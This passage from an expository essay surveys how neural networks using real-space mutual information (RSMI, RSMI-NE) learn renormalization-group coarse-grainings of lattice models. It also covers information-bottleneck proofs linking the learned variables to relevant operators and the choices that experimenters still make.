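As a distraction, they also placed pairs of spins among the dimers. The two spins in each pair fluctuated together, independently of the dimers and of all other pairs. This regularity is conspicuous but carries no information over any distance, and the trained network gave these spins zero weight. For comparison, they trained a restricted Boltzmann machine in the ordinary way, to reproduce the same samples. With few hidden units, it learned the spin pairs and missed the dimers. With enough hidden units for all the pairs, it also learned dimer patterns, but these were closer to columnar patterns, in which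 the electric field vanishes. The two networks were of the same type and trained on the same samples, but they learned different variables because their objectives differed.

### A faster estimator

The 2017 algorithm was slow. In 2021, Gökmen and colleagues published a replacement, the real-space mutual information neural estimator (RSMI-NE). *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest explanation. RSMI-NE trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, instead of modelling the probabilities of whole configurations. A real pair is a coarse value h and an environment e from the same sample; in a shuffled pair, h and e come from different samples. If H carries no information about E, no critic can distinguish the two kinds of pair.

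The critic assigns each pair a score f(h,e). For a batch of K samples,

I(H:E) ≥ average over j of log [ exp f(hⱼ,eⱼ) / ((1/K) Σᵢ exp f(hᵢ,eⱼ)) ].

The numerator contains the score of a real pair, and the denominator averages over pairings of that environment with each coarse value in the batch. In the toy case, the best critic scores a pair log 1.8 when h and the distant bit match, and log 0.2 when they differ. In a large batch the denominator is then close to 1. Real pairs match 90% of the time, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits, which is the full mutual information. A worse critic gives a lower value. The bound cannot exceed log K, but this hardly matters when H is only a bit or two.

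Because the right-hand side is a lower bound, the program can train the critic and the coarse-graining together to raise it. A binary H jumps between its values, so it has no useful gradient to train on. The program therefore starts with a nearly continuous H and gradually pushes it toward two values during training. Gökmen and colleagues report a speedup of 1,000 to 10,000 times, with a typical run taking about 30 seconds. This made wide buffers practical, so they could obtain the long-distance variables at each temperature in one run, without iterating RG steps.

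The amount of information alone distinguishes the phases of the Ising model. Below the critical temperature, Gökmen and colleagues found exactly one bit at every buffer width, because distant regions share the same direction of magnetization, up or down. In the hot phase, the information falls exponentially as the buffer widens. The filters (the patterns of weights) also differ: they are uniform in the cold phase, concentrated on the boundary near the critical point, and random in the hot phase, where distant spins are effectively uncorrelated. For an antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins tend to be opposite, the weights alternate in sign and so detect an order that an ordinary majority vote would miss.

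### Dimers that attract each other

The main test of RSMI-NE was a dimer model in which parallel neighbours attract. At low temperature, the dimers freeze into columns in one of four ways. In earlier simulations, this order disappeared at a temperature of 0.65 ± 0.01, in units of the attraction. Unusually, the model is critical at every temperature above this, meaning that correlations fall off as a power of distance, with exponents that change with temperature.

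Gökmen and colleagues used a two-bit H and trained it separately at each temperature. Below the transition, the information stayed at log 4, or two bits, which is just enough to identify one of four columnar states. Above the transition, the information was lower and decreased as a power of the buffer width. Plotting the information against temperature therefore shows where the transition occurs without an order parameter defined in advance.

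At low temperatures, the runs produced a "columnar" filter, which distinguishes horizontal dimers from vertical ones, and two "plaquette" filters, which are sensitive to one-site shifts of the pattern. The columnar filter is identical to an order parameter that physicists had already constructed by hand. At high temperatures, the runs produced the staggered filters that measure the electric field.

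The columnar filter vanished from the results above the transition, as field theory predicts. Throughout the critical phase, the columnar operator's scaling dimension is four times the plaquette operator's, so its correlations decay much faster with distance. At the transition, the columnar and plaquette scaling dimensions are 1/2 and 1/8. In the high-temperature limit they are 4 and 1, which makes the columnar operator irrelevant in two dimensions (y = 2 − 4 = −2).

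To check the match numerically, Gökmen and colleagues applied the plaquette filter at pairs of distant places in the high-temperature limit and measured how the correlation fell with distance. The fit gave a scaling dimension of 1.00037, against a theoretical value of 1. They quote no uncertainty, so the later decimals may be luck. The fit shows that the filter contains the right operator, but the filter could also contain other components that decay faster. Any variable that contains some of the plaquette operator will show the same exponent at long enough distances, because the faster-decaying components become negligible.

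Many filters were impure. Just above the transition, the runs produced mixtures of plaquette and staggered patterns, because both kinds of correlation are strong in a finite lattice. Gökmen and colleagues could recover the pure patterns by statistically analyzing many runs across a range of temperatures.

Separate runs also returned different filters that were equally good. Gökmen and colleagues did 500 runs at each temperature. In the ordered phase, some runs gave the two plaquette filters, and others gave one plaquette filter and the columnar one. Both pairs carry the full two bits, because there are three ways to split four states into two groups of two, and any two of these splits identify the state. At high temperature, the filters measured the electric field along different pairs of axes, spread evenly over all directions, and every pair retained the same information. In both phases,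 the variables found in one run can be converted into those found in another without loss.

### Later results

The early tests all had known answers. *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (Oppenheim, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an open question. The model has variables on both the sites and the bonds of a three-dimensional lattice, and two kinds of phase transition meet at one point in its phase diagram. Other physicists had conjectured that this point has a hidden continuous symmetry. If it does, its operators should include a conserved current with a scaling dimension of exactly 2.

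To look for the current, Oppenheim and colleagues extended RSMI-NE to allow non-linear coarse-grainings and projected out each operator once they had found it, so that the next run would find the next most relevant one. They first tried this on a model known to have such a current, and found it with dimension 2.02 ± 0.03. In the disputed model, the leading operators had dimensions 1.24 ± 0.01 and 1.54 ± 0.02, close to earlier estimates of 1.222 and 1.502. The next ones had dimension 2.20 ± 0.06 and were spatial derivatives of the leading operator. They found no current. The method would have missed a current too large to fit inside the block, but varying the sizes of the block and buffer did not reveal one. The method also found operators with dimensions above 2, which should be harder to detect than a current.

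The most direct recent successor deals with the purity problem. Oppenheim, Gazit and Ringel (2026), in *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning*, start from the fact that any variable on a lattice is only an approximation to an operator of the continuous theory that describes the critical point. The average spin of a patch, for example, contains the true magnetization operator plus small admixtures of its derivatives, which distort measurements on finite lattices. They trained RSMI-NE on discs of 37 spins and used the learned variables to estimate scaling dimensions, both for the Ising model and for the Potts model, in which each spin has three possible values:

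| Operator | Exact dimension | With learned variable | With standard variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ising spin | 0.125 | 0.1251 ± 0.0003 | 0.1255 ± 0.0003 |
| Ising energy | 1 | 1.0 ± 0.001 | 1.008 ± 0.005 |
| Potts spin | 0.1333 | 0.133 ± 0.001 | 0.1324 ± 0.0002 |
| Potts energy | 0.8 | 0.797 ± 0.002 | 0.838 ± 0.003 |

The gain is small for the spin operators and large for the Potts energy, where the standard variable's estimate is off from the exact value by more than twelve times its stated error. This is better evidence for P2 than the rediscovery of Kadanoff's block spin, because the learned variables differ from the textbook ones in a way that brings them closer to the operators of the theory. A physicist would not have written them down. Oppenheim and colleagues tried to imitate them with polynomials in the spins, but even polynomials with thousands of terms gave worse estimates.

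### What the network receives

According to P1, the algorithm receives only samples. This is true insofar as neither the 2017 program nor RSMI-NE uses the energy function. Gökmen and colleagues applied RSMI-NE to a system that has no energy function, a chain of sites where single units of mass break off and whole piles merge. The information peaked slightly at the transition where most of the mass gathers on one site.

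Not every learned coarse-graining meets this standard. In *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, Zhao, Fogler and You (2025) train a reversible network that separates a field into coarse variables and independent noise. The network recovers decimation for a one-dimensional chain and finds a critical point in two-dimensional φ⁴ theory. But its training objective contains the energy function of the detailed system and the assumed form of the coarse one, so its success does not support P1.

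RSMI-NE needs the spatial arrangement of the spins as well as their values. If someone scrambled the sites in the same way in every sample and kept no record of it, the data would contain the same correlations, but the program could no longer distinguish the block's surroundings from the distant environment. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the program to irregular graphs, but the user still has to supply the graph. In the 2026 work, the physicists also specify a symmetry. To get the Ising magnetization, they require a variable that changes sign when every spin flips, and to get the energy, they require one that stays the same.

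P1 was meant to exclude the physicists' expectations, but it does so only in part, because someone who knows the right answer for the Ising or dimer model can adjust the block size and the training until the algorithm produces it. The gauge model is a better test because the published conjecture predicted a current and the algorithm did not find one.

P2 needs more careful wording. The 500 dimer runs show that the learned variables match the most relevant operators only up to a change of coordinates, though they preserve the same information across runs. On a finite lattice, the variables can also be mixtures of operators. The numerical agreement comes from only a handful of lattice models. The reason to expect the same agreement in other critical systems is a partial proof, published in 2021, that the best compressions are built from the most relevant operators.

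## Why the learned variables match the relevant operators

The proof first appeared in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020), which was published in a journal a year later. Gordon and colleagues used the information bottleneck, which penalizes the information a summary keeps instead of fixing the summary's size in advance.

### A price on information

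Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much information a signal carries, but he deliberately left out which parts of it matter. Engineers who compress a signal with some loss usually choose a function to score the errors, and that choice determines which features survive. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) replaced this function with a second variable, which defines what matters in the signal. The best compression of recorded speech keeps the words if the second variable is a transcript, and the features of the voice if it is the speaker's identity.

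For a block V with environment E, the problem is to choose P(H|V) so as to

minimize I(V:H) − β I(H:E).

The first term is the information H contains about the block, and the second is the information it contains about the environment. The number β sets the trade-off between them, so that one bit about the environment justifies up to β bits of storage. At β = 0, storage is penalized and information about the environment has no weight, so the best H contains nothing about the block. As β grows, more detailed summaries become worthwhile.

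The change is abrupt, because H stays completely uninformative until β reaches a threshold. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, point out that the threshold is never below 1, since H cannot hold more information about E than it holds about V. It is often much higher. In one of their experiments, they trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after randomly flipping 20% of the labels. The network did no better than guessing when β was below 3.25, but its accuracy rose sharply just above that value.

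A very weak summary shows why. Let r be some quantity computed from the block, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let H be a coin that r biases slightly: H = ±1 with probability (1 ± mr)/2, where m is small. Then I(V:H) is about m²/2 nats. If the best predictor of r in the environment has correlation ρ with it, I(H:E) is about ρ²m²/2. The quantity to minimize is therefore

(m²/2)(1 − βρ²).

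The penalty and the benefit shrink together as m goes to zero, so weakening the summary never makes it worthwhile. A summary is worthwhile only if β exceeds 1/ρ². In the toy case from the previous section, where a distant bit copies a with 10% errors, the correlation is 0.8 and the threshold is 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. The bit b is uncorrelated with anything far away, so no value of β makes it worth keeping.

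More features appear at higher thresholds. Wu and Fischer (2020) found in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* that each transition adds the component most strongly correlated with the target among those orthogonal to what the summary already contains.

### Influence along a cylinder

The problem is to find the quantity in a block V that correlates most strongly with a distant environment E. Gordon and colleagues solve it for a lattice wrapped into a long cylinder, L sites in circumference. V and E are sections of the cylinder, separated by a buffer of L_B rings. Because the spins interact only over short distances, any information E contains about V has to pass through the buffer ring by ring.

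The transfer matrix describes one such step. Its entries give the statistical weight of each pair of configurations of two neighbouring rings, and crossing the buffer means multiplying by the matrix L_B times. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. At every ring, the pattern with the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₁, shrinks by a factor λ₁/λ₀ relative to the pattern with the largest, λ₀, and all the others shrink faster.

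In the one-dimensional chain, each "ring" is a single spin. The matrix then has entries exp(K) for equal neighbours and exp(−K) for unequal ones, and its eigenvalues are 2 cosh K and 2 sinh K. The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first is tanh K, which is the correlation between neighbouring spins.

Behind a thick buffer only the slowest-shrinking pattern still matters, and

P(v|e) ≈ P(v) [1 + ε r_v r_e], with ε = (λ₁/λ₀)^L_B.

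Here r_v is a number computed from the ring of V that touches the buffer, and r_e is the corresponding number for E. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so ε is the correlation between them. In the chain, r_v is the end spin, which is why decimation was the best one-bit summary of a long block. In the two-dimensional Ising model, r_v measures the magnetization of the edge ring.

Gordon and colleagues then substitute this expression into the equation that every optimal encoder satisfies (an encoder is a choice of P(H|V)). The result is

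P(h|v) ∝ P(h) exp(β ε² r_v ⟨r_v⟩ₕ),

where ⟨r_v⟩ₕ is the average of r_v over the blocks that receive the summary h. The configuration of the block enters only through r_v. Two blocks may differ in every interior spin, but if they have the same r_v, they get each summary with the same probability.

A result from the 1980s connects this to the renormalization group. At a critical point, on a wide cylinder, λᵢ/λ₀ = exp(−2πΔᵢ/L), where Δᵢ is the scaling dimension of an operator. The pattern that shrinks most slowly therefore belongs to the operator with the lowest scaling dimension, which is the most relevant one. The threshold 1/ε² becomes

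β_c = exp(4πΔ₁L_B/L).

### Numbers for the Ising model

For the magnetization (Δ₁ = 1/8) and the next operator, the energy (Δ = 1), the formula gives these thresholds, where the energy column assumes that H could record nothing else:

| Buffer length | Threshold, magnetization | Threshold, energy | Information from energy relative to magnetization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L/2 | 2.2 | 535 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
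| L | 4.8 | 287,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2L | 23 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last column compares two equally faint records, one of each operator. Its entries are exp(−4π × (1 − 1/8) × L_B/L), so when the buffer is as long as the cylinder is wide, the difference in scaling dimension changes the information by a factor of about 60,000. A longer buffer also weakens the signal overall, because the magnetization's own threshold rises too.

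Gordon and colleagues checked the theory on a critical Ising model small enough to solve exactly. The model was a cylinder three sites around, with a block of two rings, a buffer of nine and an environment of one. They calculated the joint probabilities of V and E, gave them to a standard bottleneck solver and varied β. Just above the threshold, the solver tended to stay at the uninformative solution, so they also started from high β and worked downward. H became informative between β = 146.340 and 146.350, and the transfer matrix predicts 146.345. Above the threshold, the probability that H pointed up varied with the edge magnetization as the theory predicts.

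This confirms the algebra and the thick-buffer approximation, but it hardly tests the link to scaling dimensions. With Δ₁ = 1/8, the wide-cylinder formula gives a threshold of about 111. This cylinder is only three sites wide, and its measured threshold corresponds to a Δ₁ of 0.132. The measurements on larger lattices in the previous section are better evidence on scaling dimensions.

### From the bottleneck to RSMI

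The RSMI algorithms have no β and instead fix the number of values that H can take. Lenggenhager and colleagues had already described this as a bottleneck problem with a summary of fixed size, and Gordon and colleagues identify it as the limit β → ∞ at that size. In this limit there is no penalty on how much information H retains about the block, so noise in H has no use and the best H is a deterministic function of the block. In the Ising model, with a one-bit H and a thick buffer, that function reduces to the sign of r_v.

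A sign does not indicate how large r_v is, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the operator itself. In their 2026 work, Oppenheim and colleagues therefore limited how strongly the network's output could bias H, so that H stayed noisy and the encoder stayed near the threshold, where the theory is most precise. After training, they discarded H and kept the output. At equal variance, their learned Ising energy had long-distance correlations about 3.5 times as strong as those of the usual lattice energy. The ratio for the spin was only 1.1. Both results agree with the theory, since the objective rewards higher correlation with distant regions.

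Letting H take more values does not necessarily make it encode more operators. If the energy carries 10⁻⁵ as much information as the magnetization, a second bit may capture more information by measuring the magnetization more finely than by measuring the energy. This would explain why the search for a current in the gauge model involved projecting out each operator before looking for the next.

Gordon and colleagues show that, just above the first threshold, the best encoder respects the system's symmetries as long as H has enough values. In a magnet, flipping every spin then flips H. If H has too few values, the best encoder can break a symmetry. In their example, V has four equally likely states arranged in a circle, and E is equally likely to be the same state as V or either of the next two around. If H has two values, splitting the states into two equal pairs keeps at most 0.057 nats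 of information about E. Singling out one state breaks the symmetry but keeps 0.085 nats.

A redundant description, by contrast, does not change the result. Gordon and colleagues consider an Ising model in which each spin is the product of two auxiliary spins. Flipping both auxiliary spins at a site changes nothing physical, so the new description has an extra symmetry at every site. The best encoder depends only on the products, so these flips do not affect it. Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that relabelling the states of the compressed variable in any reversible way leaves the threshold unchanged. The result still depends on which sites make up a block, but not on how a physicist writes down the block's state, which removes one possible source of arbitrariness from C1.

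### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several conditions, some of which matter more than others.

- The interactions have a short range. Otherwise influence can jump across the buffer, and a matrix that links neighbouring rings does not describe the system.
- The system is critical and a field theory describes it. Only the interpretation needs this. Away from a critical point the best encoder still depends on r_v alone, but the eigenvalues no longer give scaling dimensions. In the hot phase λ₁/λ₀ is exp(−1/ξ), so the threshold is exp(2L_B/ξ).
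- One operator has the lowest scaling dimension, with no ties. The two components of the electric field in the dimer model do tie, which explains why separate runs measured the field along different axes.
- The buffer is much longer than the cylinder is wide.
- E is the region beyond the buffer.

In the ordered phase of the Ising model, the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, so ε is close to 1 at every buffer width. This fits Gökmen and colleagues' result that distant regions share one bit at any width.

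The experiments mostly fall outside these conditions. They use square blocks or discs on flat lattices, and Oppenheim and colleagues used a buffer of four sites around a disc of radius three. Their learned variables still put most of their weight on the edge of the disc, as the proof requires on a cylinder. Oppenheim and colleagues suggest that this happens because a standard transformation of critical theories turns a cylinder into a plane, which is plausible but unproven. The theorem also describes the exact optimum for exact probabilities, which a network trained on finite samples may not reach.

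The derivation is complete only for the first threshold, and the order of the later ones is a reasonable extrapolation. The transfer matrix's patterns are uncorrelated, so by Wu and Fischer's rule the next distinct operator to appear should be the one with the next lowest scaling dimension. Gordon and colleagues report that one can calculate every transition for a Gaussian field theory.

### Other choices of E

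Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, study the general Gaussian case, without assuming that E is far away. If V and E are jointly Gaussian, the problem splits into independent modes and has an exact solution at every β. Let u be the fraction of a mode's variance that remains once E is known. The mode enters H at β = 1/(1 − u). Since 1 − u is a squared correlation, this is the same rule as β_c = 1/ε².

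Their solution also shares a structural feature with the renormalization group. Compressing a variable and then compressing the result is equivalent to one larger compression. The values of b = β/(β − 1) for successive steps multiply, as rescaling factors do, although the calculation involves no notion of length. For example, two steps at β = 2 each have b = 2, so together they have b = 4, the same as a single step at β = 4/3.

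Kline and Palmer then compare the bottleneck with non-perturbative RG, a family of methods that do not assume weak interactions. Many of these methods remove fluctuations gradually, using a function called a regulator to set how much each wavelength is suppressed. A noisy encoder also removes modes gradually, so it too defines a regulator. In a simple field theory where E is a random external source, uncorrelated from place to place, this regulator is the widely used Litim regulator multiplied by a factor that depends on wavelength. The comparison is limited to Gaussian statistics, where critical exponents take only their simplest values.

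Changing the statistics of the source changes which modes survive. Kline and Palmer describe a choice that makes long wavelengths disappear before short ones, the reverse of the usual order, though they warn that it behaves badly in a truly continuous system. In another of their examples, the preferred modes are not waves. They conclude that the bottleneck favours long-distance modes only if the joint probabilities of V and E make it do so, and they credit Gordon and colleagues with showing that a distant E has this effect.

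E can also be the system's future rather than a region of space. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, compress a system's present state while keeping information about its future. The time delay serves as the buffer. They prove that, for memoryless dynamics in a steady state, the first feature to appear is the one that changes most slowly. One of their examples is a particle in a landscape of four wells, grouped in two pairs. The particle's position carries about two bits about its future when noise is weak, enough to identify the well, but about one bit when noise is strong, enough to identify only the pair.

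Gordon and colleagues write that features of data are relevant only relative to a task, and also that the appeal of using a distant environment is that "the system itself defines relevance". The second remark is right in that E is part of the magnet, whereas a transcript is a label that a person attaches. Once E is the far region, the transfer matrix fully determines r_v. But the ring next to the block and the magnet's state a second later are also part of the magnet, and using either as E could favour a different summary. The theorem therefore supports only the weak reading of P3.

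The theorem also changes what P2 can contribute to the objectivity argument. Under its conditions, the two notions of relevance must agree, even though Gordon and colleagues call them a priori independent and they arose separately, one in engineering and the other in physics. This makes P2 more secure than any set of simulations could, but the agreement is no longer the kind of evidence that Perrin had. His experiments could have given several different values for Avogadro's number, whereas a bottleneck program that works correctly on a wide critical cylinder with a thick buffer could only have found the leading operator as its first feature.

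## Choices the experimenter still makes

By the theorem, a correctly working program can find only one thing in a given set-up, but a physicist has to choose that set-up. Before training starts, the physicist decides which micro-variables to record, what counts as distant, how large the block and buffer are, how many values H can take, which functions the network can represent and at what temperature to sample. Most of these choices can change what the network learns.

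### What goes into the samples

Omitting information from the measurements can change which macroscopic variable a program finds, although relabelling the states of a block does not. Suppose an instrument records only whether neighbouring spins agree in a critical two-dimensional Ising magnet. Flipping every spin leaves these records unchanged, so no function of them can give the direction of the magnetization. The most relevant operator left is the energy density, and a correct program would return that instead.

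The program also needs a notion of which sites are near each other, though the exact definition of distance matters less. On a square lattice, straight-line distance and the number of steps along the grid never differ by more than a factor of √2, so a correlation that falls as a power of one falls as the same power of the other.

The learned filters also depend on temperature. This hardly counts against the objectivity of macro-variables, because a magnet well above its critical temperature is in a different phase from one well below it, and there is no reason to expect the same macro-variables in both. But one material may have no single best coarse-graining. *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* (2021) ranks coarse-grainings by a related criterion, how much information they preserve over short distances. Above about 2.8 times the critical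 temperature, the best choice is to keep one spin per block. Between about 1.6 and 2.8 times the critical temperature, the best choice is a majority vote in which one designated spin breaks ties. Keeping one spin does especially badly near the critical point.

### Blocks, buffers and networks

With a hand-made coarse-graining, the shape of the block can determine whether the method works. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, give the example of an antiferromagnet. Averaging over square blocks cancels its alternating pattern, so J. M. J. van Leeuwen designed five-spin blocks that preserve it. They also quote Michael Fisher's advice that a renormalization group must be "apt" for the problem, and doubt that any single one could handle every kind of phase transition.

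Learning removes part of this choice, because a network that can adjust its weights finds the alternating pattern inside an ordinary square block. But it cannot find a variable that does not fit in the block. The dimer model's electric field, for example, needs a block of a certain minimum size. Blocks can also break a symmetry. In *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, Arz (2026) notes that grouping a triangular lattice into triangles leaves it symmetric under rotations by 120 degrees but not 60.

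The buffer width sets the scale of the description. Gökmen and colleagues measured how strongly the Ising filters weighted the edge of a 4×4 block compared with its interior. With a narrow buffer, the edge dominated both slightly above and slightly below the critical temperature, so the filters looked alike. As the buffer widened, the filters below the critical temperature became uniform and those above it became random. Widening the buffer therefore had the same effect as taking more RG steps, so the filter depends on the buffer in the way the RG predicts.

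RSMI-NE contains two networks, and the choice of architecture matters only for the one that does the coarse-graining. The other, the critic, estimates the information. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Gökmen and colleagues report that the results are not sensitive to such details. In its basic form, the coarse-graining network computes only a weighted sum of the block's variables. The Ising energy density is a product of neighbouring spins, which no weighted sum of spins can represent, so training on more samples does not help. This is one reason the later work uses non-linear networks.

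### One bit for a whole block

The number of values H can take matters more than one might expect. Lenggenhager and colleagues examined this in detail, starting with the ideal case in which H keeps all the information its block shares with the environment, so that I(H:E) = I(V:E). They proved that, in this case, if a system has short-range interactions and the blocks are large enough that only adjacent ones interact, the coarse-grained system also has interactions only between adjacent blocks.

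The proof is easiest to follow in a chain, where the left part can influence the right part only through the block between them. If H retains all the information that this block carries about both sides, then fixing H makes the two sides independent, which leaves no direct coupling between them. In two or three dimensions, a plane of blocks that cuts the system in half replaces the single block. The argument then also assumes that retaining all this information for each block retains it for the plane as a whole.

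This explains why a good coarse-graining avoids the proliferating couplings that make a bad one unmanageable. But physicists usually fix the size of the block and the type of H in advance, and there may then be no H that satisfies the condition. In a weakly coupled chain, for example, each of a block's two spins carries information mostly about its own side, and a binary H can copy only one of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Keeping one spin of each pair in such a chain retains only about half of the information, yet the exact calculation in the first section did not produce any longer-range couplings.

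Lenggenhager and colleagues could not prove in general that retaining more information gives simpler couplings, so they checked it for the chain. They gave the two spins in each block adjustable weights and calculated how much information H retained for each choice of weights. They then derived the new couplings as a series in K. Among rules that depended strongly on the spins, the information was highest when one weight was zero, which is decimation, and lowest when the weights were equal in size, as in majority rule. The couplings between next-nearest neighbours and among four spins vanished when the information was highest.

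Lenggenhager and colleagues found the same in a disordered chain of 16 spins, in which each bond is present or absent at random. Coarse-graining usually makes the strengths of nearby bonds depend on each other, even if they started out independent. They checked every arrangement of bonds and found that the strengths of neighbouring bonds stayed independent where H retained the most information. They also proved that, if H keeps all the information, disorder outside the block and buffer does not affect which coarse-graining is best. The best variable may therefore differ from place to place within one material, but it depends only on local conditions.

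Decimation does not win everywhere, and the reason lies in how much information is lost at each stage. In these networks H responds to a weighted sum of the block's spins, written V_Λ, where Λ stands for the weights. Processing cannot create information, so

I(H:E) ≤ I(V_Λ:E) ≤ I(V:E).

The gap on the right is the information in the block that is missing from the sum, and the gap on the left is the information in the sum that is missing from H.

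Simplified versions of the toy models that Lenggenhager and colleagues used give definite numbers. For one dimension, let a block have two spins, one copying a random bit on its left and the other copying an independent random bit on its right. For two dimensions, let a block have four spins that all copy the same distant bit, each with a separate 20% chance of error. In bits, the three quantities are:

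| Block and rule | I(H:E) | I(V_Λ:E) | I(V:E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dimension, keep one spin | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One dimension, majority | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two dimensions, keep one spin | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Two dimensions, majority | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In one dimension, the sum of the two spins carries more information than either spin alone, but it can be −2, 0 or 2, and a binary variable cannot encode all three values. When the spins disagree, which happens half the time, majority rule picks a value at random and loses the information the sum contained. If one designated spin breaks the ties instead, majority rule for two spins becomes decimation. Choosing the most informative sum first and encoding it afterwards would therefore give the wrong answer, so the algorithm has to optimize both stages together.

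In two dimensions the environment is in one piece, so all four spins carry information about the same thing and their errors partly cancel. Ties are also rarer, at 15% instead of 50%. Majority rule still loses some information in the encoding, but it keeps nearly twice as much as a single spin does. A majority of three spins does exactly as well as a majority of four in this example, and Lenggenhager and colleagues saw the same coincidence in their model.

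These are toy models, but the contrast matches what physicists know about the Ising model itself. On a square lattice, decimation has no fixed point that describes the critical point, while simulations suggest that majority rule has one. Apenko's *Information theory and renormalization group flows* (2009) gives an information-theoretic reason. Decimation divides the lattice into interleaved sublattices with equal entropy and keeps one. Because the sublattices are correlated, their entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole lattice, so the kept spins have more entropy per spin than the original ones did. Entropy per spin must stay the same at a fixed point, so decimation cannot have one at a critical point, where the sublattices are strongly correlated. The argument does not apply to majority rule, under which the entropy per spin can rise or fall.

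The link between information and simple couplings does not single out RSMI, because in *Minimizing couplings*, preserving short-range information also suppresses new couplings. If it did, it would be a good independent reason to prefer RSMI, since simplicity is a different criterion from influence at long distances. It is an open question when the two criteria select the same coarse-graining.

### Couplings that do not exist

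Some coarse-grainings can fail to produce couplings at all, which is a worse defect than producing complicated ones. An RG step always yields probabilities for the block spins, but a flow of couplings also requires an energy function that produces those probabilities. In a finite system, taking the logarithm of the probabilities gives such a function, as long as every configuration has a nonzero probability. But a sharp phase transition requires an infinite system, where the total energy is infinite and couplings can't always be recovered from the probabilities.

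Van Enter and colleagues proved that it does fail for several standard coarse-grainings of the Ising model at low temperature. Their proofs cover decimation with any spacing in two or more dimensions, and averages over blocks with an even number of sites per side. They also cover majority rule on a square lattice for certain block sizes, beginning with 7×7, 41×41 and 239×239. They had no majority-rule proof for 2×2 or 3×3 blocks, though they thought the obstacles were technical. For block averages, the failure occurs at every magnetic field strength if the temperature is low enough.

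The cause is a phase transition among the discarded spins. In decimation on a square lattice, the kept spins can be fixed in an alternating pattern so that their influences on the discarded spins cancel. At low temperature, the discarded spins then align with one another, either mostly up or mostly down. Very distant kept spins can determine which, and the discarded spins transmit that influence to a kept spin at the centre, even though all the kept spins in between are fixed. No energy function whose interactions have finite total strength at each site can produce this, even if their range is unlimited. The exact alternating pattern has probability zero, but patterns that match it over a large region do occur and have the same effect.

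Van Enter and colleagues also proved that a given coarse-graining gives either one set of new couplings or none, and that where it gives one, the new couplings vary continuously with the old.

The failures matter less for critical points than they may seem to, because most of them occur at low temperature. In two dimensions, van Enter and colleagues knew of none at the critical temperature. More than thirty years later, Arz still calls it an open question whether the usual map is well defined at a continuous transition. Arz avoids the problem by defining each step on a sequence of ever larger finite lattices. The resulting map is continuous, can be repeated indefinitely and covers practically all short-range models. But Arz has not yet shown that it has a fixed point at the critical temperature, or that it agrees with the usual map wherever the usual map exists.

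The learned variables don't depend on whether the new energy function exists, because RSMI uses only probabilities. Scaling dimensions mostly don't depend on it either. Van Enter and colleagues point out that the decay of correlations at the critical point can be calculated from the probabilities alone, whereas the exponent ν refers to temperature, a coefficient in the energy function. Defining a relevant operator as one whose coupling grows does require couplings. Where these don't exist, a defender of P3 can use the decay of correlations instead and call an operator relevant if Δ is below d.

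Applying the argument outside physics also carries a risk. Van Enter and colleagues report a remark by a colleague in Rome that every scientific model leaves out variables judged unimportant, which amounts to a kind of decimation. If the omitted variables are strongly coupled to the rest, the remaining variables may have no exact energy function.

### What survives a change of scheme

Two physicists who use different block rules will generally get different coarse variables, couplings and fixed points, and one of them may find no fixed point. They should still agree on the critical temperature of the original magnet, the critical exponents and the universality class. The exponents must agree if the two schemes differ only by a smooth, reversible change of couplings, from **K** to f(**K**). If the first scheme has its fixed point at **K**\*, the second has its fixed point at f(**K**\*). Near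 the fixed point, an RG step acts as a matrix M in the first scheme and as FMF⁻¹ in the second, where F is the matrix of derivatives of f. These matrices have the same eigenvalues, which determine the exponents.

Not all pairs of schemes are related in this way, but there is a more basic reason to expect their exponents to agree. An experimenter can measure how a magnet's correlation length grows near the critical temperature without choosing a block spin, and a scheme that gave a different exponent would be wrong. So the exponents are robust partly because they are properties of the magnet rather than of the coarse-graining. This argument doesn't apply to the coarse variables, which exist only once somebody has chosen a scheme.

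### Settings that the data can fix

Someone who defends P1 can reply that the samples themselves determine some of the settings. For the number of hidden variables, Gökmen and colleagues suggest adding binary components to H until the information stops rising. In the cold phase of the dimer model, one component captured one bit, two captured two bits, and further components added nothing. In the high-temperature limit, with a buffer of four sites, two components captured about half a bit between them, twice as much as one. Extra components merely repeated combinations of the first two. One component was enough for the Ising model. (A similar levelling-off occurs on a quasicrystal.)

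The plateau is exact in the cold phase, but at a critical point it is partly a matter of judgement. Less relevant operators also carry a little information over any finite distance, so the curve may keep rising by amounts too small to detect, and the point where it seems to stop depends on the buffer and the number of samples. Gökmen and colleagues also found that a continuous H gave the same filters as a binary one for hot dimers, but at low temperature, restricting H to two values helped the program find the right filters from limited data. Lenggenhager and colleagues had left open whether an algorithm could also optimize the type and number of coarse variables, and this procedure partly answers that question.

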